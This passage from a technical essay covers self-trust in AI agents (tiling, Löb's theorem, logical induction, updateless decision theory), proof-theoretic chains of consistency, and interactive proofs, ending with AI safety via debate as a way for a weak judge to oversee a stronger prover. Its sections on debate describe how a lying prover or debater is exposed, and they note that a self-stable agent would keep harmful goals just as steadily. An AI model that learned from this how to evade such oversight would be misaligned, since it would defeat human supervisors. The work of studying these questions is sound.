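The rule also has a limit. Suppose a prover displays A after proving A, or after proving that A is provable, and so on, without displaying the number of repetitions. The agent can then prove only that some number of repetitions leads to A, so it cannot use the lemma. If the prover displays A and the number 1,584, the agent can use it, and can pass A on with the number 1,585. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky first thought that needing the number was a fault in the proposal. Fallenstein came to see the number as what has to decrease, because anyone who follows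 it back 1,585 steps finds whoever proved A. Unlike a descending tower, this countdown does not reduce mathematical strength.

Weaver did not think the simple rule was enough. His *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* instead adds to PA a predicate for what an agent may assert. Any such system that is sound about arithmetic "effectively verifies its own soundness", but the predicate's axioms do not assume that every statement either is or is not assertible.

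James Payor returned to the chocolate puzzle in May 2025, in *Working through a small tiling result*. He calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good. His program accepts exactly those successors that it can prove good. Proving that the program itself is good is then trivial, because every successor it accepts comes with the required proof. The parent no longer proves in advance that all future proofs will be correct, only that there will be a proof each time. Payor calls the method brittle. For example, his program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although people who trust PA would see nothing wrong with that successor.

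### Reasoners that are never certain

A reader of Fallenstein's parable objected that a real theorem prover always has a small chance of error, so results about perfect proof might not apply to real AI. Fallenstein agreed that real reasoners must use probabilities and that the problem might disappear when they do. But an AI studying another's source code would probably still use deduction, even if it was unsure that the hardware ran the code correctly.

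If certainty is impossible, the parent could accept a small risk at each handover. Suppose the risk is 1% at the first handover and halves at each one after that. The risks then add up to at most 2%, which limits the chance that the chain ever fails, however long it gets. A commenter suggested something similar to Payor, who replied that someone must still explain why those probabilities are trustworthy.

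Probabilities weaken the paradoxes behind Löb's theorem. An agent that gave a probability of 0.3 to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half", and knew this exactly, would have to conclude that the sentence was certainly true. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an approach by Paul Christiano in which agents know their own probabilities only approximately. If an agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can then give the self-referential sentence a probability of exactly one half without being certain whether the true value is slightly lower. This is consistent, but no program can compute such probabilities in full.

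*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, though it runs far too slowly for practical use. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade bets on the statements. The prices must not let any efficient trader make unlimited profits at limited risk. A trader that could predict a systematic error in tomorrow's prices could profit from it, so the prices must eventually rule out such errors. As a result, the algorithm comes to trust its future probabilities. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability of 0.9, its present probability for that statement approaches 0.9.

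This trust is more like the schoolteacher's notebook of eclipses than a proof, because it comes from removing errors over time. The guarantee holds only in the limit. Early on, an inductor's beliefs can be almost anything, and the theorem gives no bound on how long they take to become good. The theorem is also about the same inductor at a later time, so it may not tell us much about a successor built differently.

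*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a self-improving system cannot fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies systems that adopt only verified changes. These systems face a related limit, because no program can decide correctly, for every possible change to every program, whether it would be an improvement. A system could still verify some changes and reject the rest.

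### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

An agent can also trust its later self without proving that every action will be safe. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other agent. The agents in the paper choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

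Ordinary agents of this kind often want to change themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, it gives you $100 provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, though, paying only loses you $10. An agent that will refuse then has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, in which the agent always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. A UDT agent pays the $10, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

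Their first theorem covers a version of the agent that chooses a single plan covering every situation. It assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

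The remaining theorems cover a more realistic version that chooses each action when the situation arises. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now. The second theorem assumes that such traps do not occur, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

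The third theorem replaces this with five more detailed assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification:* a modification can change only one response, and cannot force further modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* changing a future response is worth exactly as much as pretending to change it and then giving that response anyway.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it will follow UDT, though it need not know what it will do.
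- *Action coordination:* the agent is certain that the best later action, taken on its own, is also the best in combination with its best present action.
- *Faith in joint argmax:* the agent expects the later action that its procedure picks to be worth at least as much as the best available combination of present and later actions.

The proof then compares forcing some later action with leaving the choice open. Forcing an action cannot yield more value than the best combination of actions, and the agent expects its later self to achieve that value anyway. So the agent has nothing to gain by interfering, even though it cannot predict what its later self will do.

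The argument relies heavily on the last assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent does not have to predict its action, but it must either judge the action's value as accurately as if it could, or overestimate that value. Logical induction might eventually replace this assumption with something an agent could learn, but the researchers had not found a suitable way to combine logical induction with UDT.

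Even without these problems, the theorem would show that the agent sees no benefit in changing itself by its own goals and beliefs, which is different from what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent was looking for. An agent with harmful goals could meet all five assumptions and would keep those goals just as steadily.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge its later choices. The error carries through the proof without growing, and under suitable learning conditions the average error shrinks to zero. The agent may still sometimes prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference averages to zero in the long run.

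This version has its own limitations. One form of the result assumes that an agent learns nothing about its choice in one situation from its choice in another. Another form drops that assumption but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often. This guarantees learning, but it is a poor rule when one of the actions is irreversible and disastrous. Both forms also assume that the agent and its modified self share a single set of probabilities. Whether the result extends to a successor that forms its own beliefs is still open.

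## Can theories vouch for one another without end?

The agents in the previous section needed a chain of theories in which each one could vouch for the next and none had to be weaker than the one before it. Logicians study such chains in two directions. In a descending chain, each theory proves that the next one is consistent. In an ascending chain, each theory adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent.

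### Why theories cannot vouch in a circle

Suppose that A and B are theories that include basic arithmetic, that A proves B consistent, and that B proves A consistent. Then A can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose A is inconsistent. Then some finite proof in A ends in a contradiction.
2. B can check that proof, so B proves that A is inconsistent.
3. B also proves that A is consistent, so B is inconsistent.
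4. But A has a proof that B is consistent. So A must be consistent after all.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So A is inconsistent, and by steps 2 and 3 so is B.

The same steps show that if A proves B consistent and B proves C consistent, then A proves C consistent. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that the first theory in a longer circle could chain the proofs this way until it proved its own consistency.

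### Chains that never reach a bottom

This argument does not apply to an endless chain, which never returns to its start. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that a program can generate an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all extending Peano arithmetic (PA), in which each theory proves the next one consistent.

A small change to the guarded tower in the previous section gives an example. Let Tₙ be PA alone if some number up to *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. Otherwise, let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZF is consistent, the first case never arises.

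The proof that T₀ is consistent follows one by the logician Albert Visser, which Łełyk and Walsh reproduce. If ZF were inconsistent, the sequence would stop at the first contradiction, and T₀ would be PA with a finite stack of consistency axioms. ZF proves that every such theory is consistent, so it proves that either ZF or T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and so conclude that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot do this if it is consistent, so T₀ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that as well, contradicting its own axiom that T₁ is consistent. So T₁ is consistent, and the same reasoning applies to T₂ and every later theory.

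All the axioms in this sequence are therefore true. The guarded tower had a false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent, because its axioms were stronger, stating that whatever the next theory proves is true.

PA can prove each step of the descent separately, but it cannot prove that every step holds, because it cannot rule out that the exception arises somewhere. More generally, Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay proved that if a program lists consistent theories that extend PA, then PA cannot prove that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent.

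### Stronger guarantees

Consistency is a weak guarantee, since even PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent. Logicians grade stronger guarantees by the form of the statements they cover. A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a program can carry out. An example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every number, there is a number such that the pair passes this test", as in "for every number there is a larger prime".

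A theory is *1-consistent* if adding any true Π₁ sentence leaves it consistent, and *2-consistent* if the same holds for any true Π₂ sentence. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is not 1-consistent, because it contradicts the true Π₁ sentence that PA is consistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, found that endless descents exist for 1-consistency but not for 2-consistency. Every theory in their descent for 1-consistency has the false axiom that a certain fragment of PA proves a false statement. Let *p* be the number that encodes the supposed proof. Roughly speaking, theory *n* adds the axiom that a stack of *p* − *n* reflection principles is trustworthy. Each theory can prove the next one 1-consistent because the next one's stack is one level lower. Unlike the countdowns in the previous section, *p* − *n* never runs out, because no actual number encodes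 such a proof.

No program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. The reason is easiest to see in a related result about theories that extend ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to PA. Such a theory is *Π¹₁-sound* if all its theorems of the form "every set of numbers has this arithmetical property" are true. Equivalently, adding any true statement of the form "some set of numbers has this arithmetical property" leaves the theory consistent.

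Let D be the statement that there is an endless sequence of theories extending ACA₀ in which the first is Π¹₁-sound and each proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh (2021) refute D with a short argument in *Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations*. Suppose D is true, and let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence.

1. Let F be the statement that some endless sequence begins with T₁ and that each theory in it proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. F is true, because T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on is such a sequence.
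2. A set of numbers can encode a whole sequence, so F says that a certain kind of set exists. Since T₀ is Π¹₁-sound, T₀ plus F is consistent.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is Π¹₁-sound. Together with F, this implies D.
4. So ACA₀ plus D is consistent.

This reasoning uses only ACA₀ and D, so ACA₀ plus D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

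The argument rules out every endless sequence, because a set of numbers can encode any of them. The version for 2-consistency covers only sequences that a program can list. For those, "every theory on the list proves the next one 2-consistent" is a Π₂ sentence, since it means that for every place on the list there is a certain proof. If the sentence is true, a 2-consistent T₀ must be compatible with it. A theory that is only 1-consistent might not be, so the argument fails for 1-consistency.

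### Vouching by name or by description

The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether slightly more complicated sequences could give an endless descent for 2-consistency. In the simplest case, a program computes the sequence using an oracle that determines whether any given program halts.

Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. If the formula picks out, for each *n*, a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ, then no such descent exists at this level of complexity, though slightly more complicated formulas do produce one. A descent does exist if the formula instead picks out the axioms of Tₙ one by one.

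This choice makes no difference for a sequence that an ordinary program can list, because each theory can prove what the program will output next. If listing the sequence requires an oracle, Tₙ may be able to prove that whatever theory fits the description of the next one is 2-consistent, but not which axioms that theory has. A regulator would be in a similar position if she approved "whichever surgeon the hospital hires next" without being able to find out who that was.

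Łełyk and Walsh also considered a stricter kind of vouching, in which Tₙ proves the 2-consistency of the next theory by naming a specific program. That kind of descent is also impossible at this level of complexity, provided that each theory can prove that the sequence has a next entry.

### What a descending chain adds

Logicians have built all the known endless descents with self-reference or similar tricks. By contrast, the theories that mathematicians actually use seem to line up in order of strength with no endless descents, as *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes. Nobody has proved that they must, partly because nobody has precisely defined a "natural" theory. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (Pakhomov and Lazar, 2026) proves it for a family of theories built from reflection principles, which includes several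 standard extensions of ACA₀. Whether the family includes every natural theory in its range depends on what counts as natural.

Whether or not a descending chain ends, it doesn't let its first theory prove anything new. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and T₁ proves that every number passes some computable test. If a number failed, T₁ would also prove that it failed, and so would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T₀, so T₀ also proves that every number passes. Repeating the argument shows that T₀ proves every Π₁ theorem of every later theory.

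T₁ may prove more complicated statements that T₀ does not, but a proof that T₁ is consistent is no reason to believe them. If T₀ proves that all of T₁'s theorems in some wider class are true, then T₀ can prove those theorems itself. So the later theories in a descending chain add nothing to the first among the statements that the chain's guarantees cover, much as Milawa's first level could already prove everything its eleventh accepts.

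### Adding axioms on the way up

In an ascending chain, each theory proves something new. Write Con(T) for the sentence that T is consistent, let T₀ be PA, and let

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂),

and so on. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA), but T₁ has it as an axiom. T₁ cannot prove Con(T₁), but T₂ can. If PA is sound, then Con(PA) is true, so T₁ is sound too, and so is every later theory. Alan Turing studied such sequences in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, and logicians now call them Turing progressions.

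But T₁ vouches for PA, not the reverse, since T₁ includes the axiom that PA is consistent. Anyone who moves from PA to T₁ therefore accepts a new axiom. They may have an excellent reason to accept it, because it would be odd to rely on everything PA proves while doubting that PA is consistent. But that reason is their own trust in PA, which no theorem of PA expresses. The extra strength comes from the new axioms, and the chain only determines which axiom is added next.

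The sequence can continue past all the finite stages by using ordinals, which extend ordinary counting. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω. T_ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and T_ω₊₁ adds Con(T_ω).

The definition is no longer complete at this point, because writing Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic requires choosing a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs produce the same list, and PA may be unable to prove that their lists are the same. A program that lays out the stages up to some ordinal is called an *ordinal notation*. What T_ω₊₁ proves depends on the notation as well as the ordinal.

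### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 with which T_ω₊₁ proves that sentence. No consistent theory that a program can list proves all of these sentences. Iterating consistency can therefore seem to overcome a large part of Gödel's incompleteness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a short proof. Let θ be the sentence that every number passes a certain test. We write a program *e* that lays out the stages. Given *n*, it runs the test on every number from 0 to *n*. If they all pass, *e* names the ordinary stage Tₙ. If any fails, *e* names the stage just after the limit of its own sequence. Programs can refer to their own code, so this definition is legitimate.

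Let L be the theory that combines all the stages *e* names.

1. Suppose θ is false. Then from some point on, *e* names L + Con(L).
2. L contains every stage that *e* names, so L contains Con(L).
3. L therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
4. So if L is consistent, θ is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning. L + Con(L) contains PA and has the consistency of L as an axiom, so it proves θ. If θ is true, *e* never finds a failure, so L is the ordinary T_ω and L + Con(L) is a sound theory at stage ω + 1.

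Turing judged the theorem to be "of no value" as a way of proving things, because accepting *e* as a notation amounts to assuming θ. In *Progressions of theories*, a mailing-list discussion, the logician Torkel Franzen (2003) added that the infinitely many axioms Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on are "not used at all". The same trick works in one step. A program can list the axioms of PA, testing θ on one more number after each axiom and adding "0 = 1" to the list if a number ever fails. If θ is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, but PA plus the statement that this list is consistent proves θ immediately. Turing's version needs stage ω only because his rules don't allow an unusual description of the axioms before then.

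Another participant in the *Progressions of theories* discussion objected that the final theory's axioms do play a role, because Turing's proof shows θ to be equivalent to the consistency of that whole theory. This is a fair description of Con(L), which the proof needs, but the one-step version proves just as much without intermediate stages.

The information about θ comes from whoever chose *e*. Nothing in the chain checks that choice. If θ is false, *e* is not a notation for any ordinal, and L is inconsistent. So someone who accepts L + Con(L) without knowing whether θ is true may be accepting a theory that proves everything. Someone who has confirmed that *e* is a proper notation already knows that θ is true.

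### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

Turing conjectured that a progression with stronger axioms could reach every truth of arithmetic. He proposed adding the reflection principle "if T proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is not enough. The axiom adds nothing if T proves φ, and otherwise it follows from the true Π₁ sentence "T does not prove φ". So everything the progression proves can also be proved from PA plus all true Π₁ sentences, which leaves some true Π₂ sentences unproved.

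Feferman then used a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*. For each property φ, it adds the axiom

for every number *x*, if T proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*).

Uniform reflection lets us go from "T proves φ of each number separately" to "φ holds of all numbers". PA could not take this step in the hydra game. With uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)), given a suitable notation.

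*Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains how Feferman's proof works. The proof starts from an idealised rule that lets one conclude that all numbers have a property once there is a proof for each number. Nobody could write out infinitely many proofs, but Feferman simulated the rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof that makes the role of the notation clearer. For any sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along this ordering proves a form of induction along it, and φ follows. The ordering therefore encodes whether φ is true before any axioms are added.

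They also found that a path of length ω + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₃ sentence, which has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and that ω² + 1 is enough for any true Π₅ sentence. Shorter paths do not always work. Turing had wondered whether the length of the shortest path could measure how deep a theorem is. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result because, if one may choose any notation, such short paths are enough for every theorem of a given form, which makes length a poor measure of depth.

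The problem Turing noticed therefore remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising that a notation is proper and yields φ is at least as hard as recognising that φ is true. No single notation works for every true Π₁ sentence. If one did, a program could list the theorems of a consistent theory that proved every such sentence, which is impossible. Feferman showed that certain infinite paths through the notations yield all the truths of arithmetic, but Walsh reports that identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths directly.

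### Choosing the path in advance

Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev prevent people from hiding the answer in the notation by first fixing a well-behaved ordering and then building the sequence of theories along it. The path is then the same for every sentence, so nobody can tailor it to the sentence they want to prove. *Transfinite Progressions* (Franzén, 2004) contrasts this approach with Turing and Feferman's.

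Under this restriction, the number of steps does measure strength. Beklemishev starts with a weak theory of arithmetic and counts how many times one must add a consistency axiom to prove all the Π₁ theorems of a stronger theory. For PA, the answer is ε₀, the limit of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For PA + Con(PA), it is ε₀ × 2, so on this scale, accepting that PA is consistent adds as much as reaching PA did.

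The restriction also brings back incompleteness, because any path that a program can follow misses some true Π₁ sentences. Someone also still has to choose the ordering. Logicians generally agree on which notations are natural, but they have no definition that separates those from notations like Turing's *e*. Even with the standard notation for ε₀, a user has to accept that the ordering has no endless descents, which PA cannot prove.

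## When do more rounds of questioning let a weak judge settle harder questions?

A theory in an ascending chain grows stronger only because someone accepts a new axiom, but a judge who can question a more capable prover may settle harder questions without taking the prover's word for anything, as the colour-blind judge did. Whether more rounds help depends on how the judge chooses her questions and whether anyone argues the other side.

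### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists describe which problems a judge can settle by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes. A program solves a problem in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that programs can solve this way, such as testing whether a number is prime. The judge in this section has only polynomial time, so on her own she can settle roughly the problems in P.

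*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the harder example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if a prover names the 300 people, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. For networks and groups of any size, this problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. However, there is no obvious short proof that such a group doesn't exist.

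PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go on a board of any size, with a limit on the number of moves. A program can try every sequence of moves and reuse the same memory each time, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

PSPACE contains NP, and NP contains P, but nobody has proved that any of the three differ. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Most of the gains described below exist only if such classes differ.

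### Conversations that collapse

If the judge questions one prover and uses no randomness, more rounds don't let her settle harder questions. Each question she asks depends only on the claim and the answers so far, so the prover can predict it and write out the entire conversation in advance. She then checks that each question is the one she would have asked and that the ending would have satisfied her. This transcript is an ordinary short proof, so any number of rounds lets her settle only problems in NP, which she could already settle with a single message.

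If the judge does toss coins, she can no longer be certain of the result. The lecture notes *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* give the usual standard. An honest prover must convince her of a true claim with high probability, and no strategy may give a prover more than a low probability of convincing her of a false one.

Babai and Moran (1988) studied a version in which King Arthur questions the wizard Merlin and tosses his coins in public. They showed that any fixed number of rounds, however large, can be reduced to two, in which Arthur tosses all his coins and then Merlin replies once.

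The main step in the argument takes a round where Merlin speaks before Arthur tosses his coins and swaps the order. A cheating Merlin can then fit his message to the coins, but this hardly helps him if Arthur repeats his test enough times. Suppose the message has 20 bits, so Merlin has about a million to choose from. Arthur can repeat the test until any particular false message has only a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The chance that any of the million passes is then about one in a thousand. After enough swaps, all of Arthur's tosses come before all of Merlin's messages.

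Each reversal makes the messages longer, and the growth compounds, so the messages stay manageable if the number of rounds is fixed but not if it grows with the length of the question.

The colour-blind judge kept her coin tosses secret, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that secrecy isn't essential. Any conversation with secret coins has a version with public coins and at most two more rounds, so any fixed number of rounds collapses with secret coins too.

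Two rounds with coins seem to give only slightly more than NP. They probably cannot show in general that a network has no group of 300 mutual friends. As Babai and Moran explain, if two rounds could settle every problem of this kind, a series of classes above NP would be the same, and most researchers think they differ.

A conversation also makes a poor link in a longer chain. Anyone can recheck a written proof, but the record of a conversation is convincing only to someone who trusts that the judge's coin tosses were random, since a dishonest judge could have picked tosses that suited the prover. For two-round proofs, Babai and Moran suggest that everyone could agree on one random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and keep the prover's reply so that others can check it later.

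### A conversation that does not collapse

Babai conjectured that even a growing number of rounds would reduce to two. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan then found a protocol called *sum-check*, which gives strong evidence against the conjecture.

In this example, the prover claims that the values of

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

add up to 12 over the eight ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The judge could easily add eight values herself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰. Both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, so there are only *p* different numbers.

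1. The prover sends 8X³ + 2X + 1, which he says is the sum of g over x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is X. The judge finds that its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which add up to 12 as claimed. She picks a random number, say 2, and works out the value there, 69.
2. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 69 when x₁ is 2. He sends 34 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The judge picks 3, where the value is 37.
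3. The prover has to show that g adds up to 37 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3. He sends 16 + 5X. Its values are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The judge picks 6, where the value is 46.
4. The judge works out g(2, 3, 6) herself. It is 16 + 12 + 18, or 46, so she accepts.

Each round replaces a claim with one about a sum half as long. The judge compares only the last claim with g itself.

Suppose the prover claims 13. His first message must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 13, so it cannot be the true polynomial. Say he sends 8X³ + 3X + 1. At the judge's random number, 2, this gives 71, but the true value is 69, so he has another false claim to defend. He might then send 35 + X and 16 + 6X, which pass the judge's sum checks. But the last message gives 52 at 6, and the judge finds that g(2, 3, 6) is 46.

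A cheating prover escapes detection only if the judge randomly picks a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree in at most three places, and two different straight lines in at most one. The judge rejects any message whose degree is too high. The prover's total chance of escaping over the three rounds is therefore at most (3 + 1 + 1)/*p*, or 5/*p*. If *p* is about a billion, that is about five in a billion.

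The judge has to pick from all *p* numbers, although the original sum used only 0 and 1. If she picked only 0 or 1, the prover could put his entire error into one of the eight values, and she would find it only one time in eight. With 100 variables she would almost never find it. Polynomials spread the error out, because a lie about one value changes nearly all the others.

This protocol can settle questions about logic too. If we replace "*y* and *z*" with *yz*, "not *y*" with 1 − *y*, and "*y* or *z*" with *y* + *z* − *yz*, a logical formula becomes a polynomial. If we add up its values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, we get the number of settings that make the formula true. For example, we can write a formula that can be made true exactly when a certain network has a group of 300 mutual friends. If the count is zero, there is no such group, and the prover can use the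 protocol to convince the judge of this.

The prover may have to do an enormous amount of work. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a method that does such counts in less than exponential time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method is still an exhaustive search on every formula that any computer could hold in memory.

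Adi Shamir extended the protocol to every problem in PSPACE. A judge questioning one prover cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with limited memory could work through every possible conversation and find the prover's best replies. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems a judge can settle by questioning one prover. More rounds therefore let the judge settle harder problems, provided that the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question and that PSPACE is larger than the class of problems two rounds can settle.

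### Debate

The sum-check judge exposes a lie by choosing questions at random. In *debate*, a second prover points to the lie, so the judge doesn't need randomness.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three, so Alice splits that range and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two, so she claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the one in 14–15, so she has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

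The judge did some addition and tested one number. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes only about 100 such steps. If Alice tells the truth, she can always split her total into two correct subtotals, so Bob never finds a false claim to attack.

Debates of different lengths correspond to different classes:

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions she can answer alone | P |
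| 1 | Is there an *x* that she would accept? | NP |
| 2 | Is there an *x* that she would accept whatever *y* Bob replied? | Σ₂P |
| *n* | The same, with *n* alternating choices | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | The same, with a number of choices that grows with the question | PSPACE |

Two statements can settle whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has 300 members. Alice names a group of 300, and Bob tries to name a larger one. Longer debates let each side find flaws in the other's objections. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob says Bali would be better. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

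The classes P, NP, Σ₂P, Σ₃P and so on form the *polynomial hierarchy*. If NP and Σ₂P, or any two later neighbours, were equal, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that every higher level would equal them too. Extra statements beyond that point would then add nothing to a debate of fixed length. Unless the hierarchy collapses, each extra statement lets the judge settle more questions. Even if it did collapse, a debate whose length grows with the question might still let the judge settle more, because PSPACE could be larger than the entire hierarchy.

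When Arthur, the weak judge, questions Merlin, the prover, for any fixed number of rounds, the conversation can be cut to two rounds and still settle the same questions. Debates apparently can't be shortened this way. Arthur can toss his coins before Merlin speaks because nearly all tosses would expose a lie. In a debate, Bob may have only one reply that exposes Alice's lie, and he can't choose it until he has heard her.

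Debate can also save the judge effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that she can settle any PSPACE problem while reading very little of what the debaters write. The number of bits she has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### When nobody can write down the judge's rule

One prover can already take the judge to PSPACE, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why oversight of AI needs a second. In sum-check, the judge finishes by evaluating g at numbers such as 2, 3 and 6, although the original question involved only 0 and 1. She can do this because she has a formula for g. But suppose the question is whether a long contract is fair, and the only test is what a person thinks of each clause. Nobody has a formula for that person's judgement, and asking them about a clause that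 is "6 included" makes no sense.

Theorists represent such a judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. For some black boxes, a judge who questions a single prover cannot settle every problem in PSPACE. Debate avoids this limit because it ends with an ordinary question, such as whether one clause is fair. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model and aims to keep the number of questions to the black box low, since each one takes up a person's time.

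### Provers in separate rooms

Extra provers can help the judge even if they are on the same side, as long as they cannot communicate. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, recalls that when he wrote his thesis in 1989, nobody knew whether several provers gave the judge more power than one did. A year later he, Babai and Lund proved that several provers let her settle the questions in a class called NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long.

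A short program can determine who is friends with whom in a network of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ accounts. If someone claims that the network has a group of 2⁵⁰⁰ mutual friends, they can't prove it by listing the members, because the list would be too long for anyone to write down or check.

A single prover could make up parts of the list as the judge asked about them, fitting each answer to her earlier questions. Two provers in separate rooms can't safely do this, because neither knows what the judge is asking the other, and she can compare their answers. Their best strategy is to answer as if both were reading from one complete proof. The judge has them use a form of proof in which any error affects many places, as with the polynomials in sum-check, so a few random questions are enough to check it.

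This gain is proved, unlike the gains from one prover or from debate, which depend on unproved conjectures. Mathematicians have shown that NEXP is larger than NP, so the judge can settle questions that no short written proof could settle for her. Researchers expect that NEXP is also larger than PSPACE, though no one has proved it. But Fortnow reports that in 2026 Adam Bouland and four colleagues, building on another paper from that year, found the first black box with which several provers can do something that one cannot.

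Debate can also use isolation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate, which expands the class of problems it can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. A debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not heard the rest of the debate, so the opponent can't keep changing its story to suit each question.

### Comparing ways to supervise AI

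In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compared several proposals for supervising AI by the complexity classes they can reach. He assumed that the human can solve any problem in P and that training has made the model perfect. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in that class, the human can give feedback that makes the perfect model answer correctly. The table uses his corrected list from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Each entry is a minimum, because he did not rule out that the proposals could reach larger classes.

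| Proposal | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| The model imitates the human | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification, with answers short enough for the human to read | EXP |
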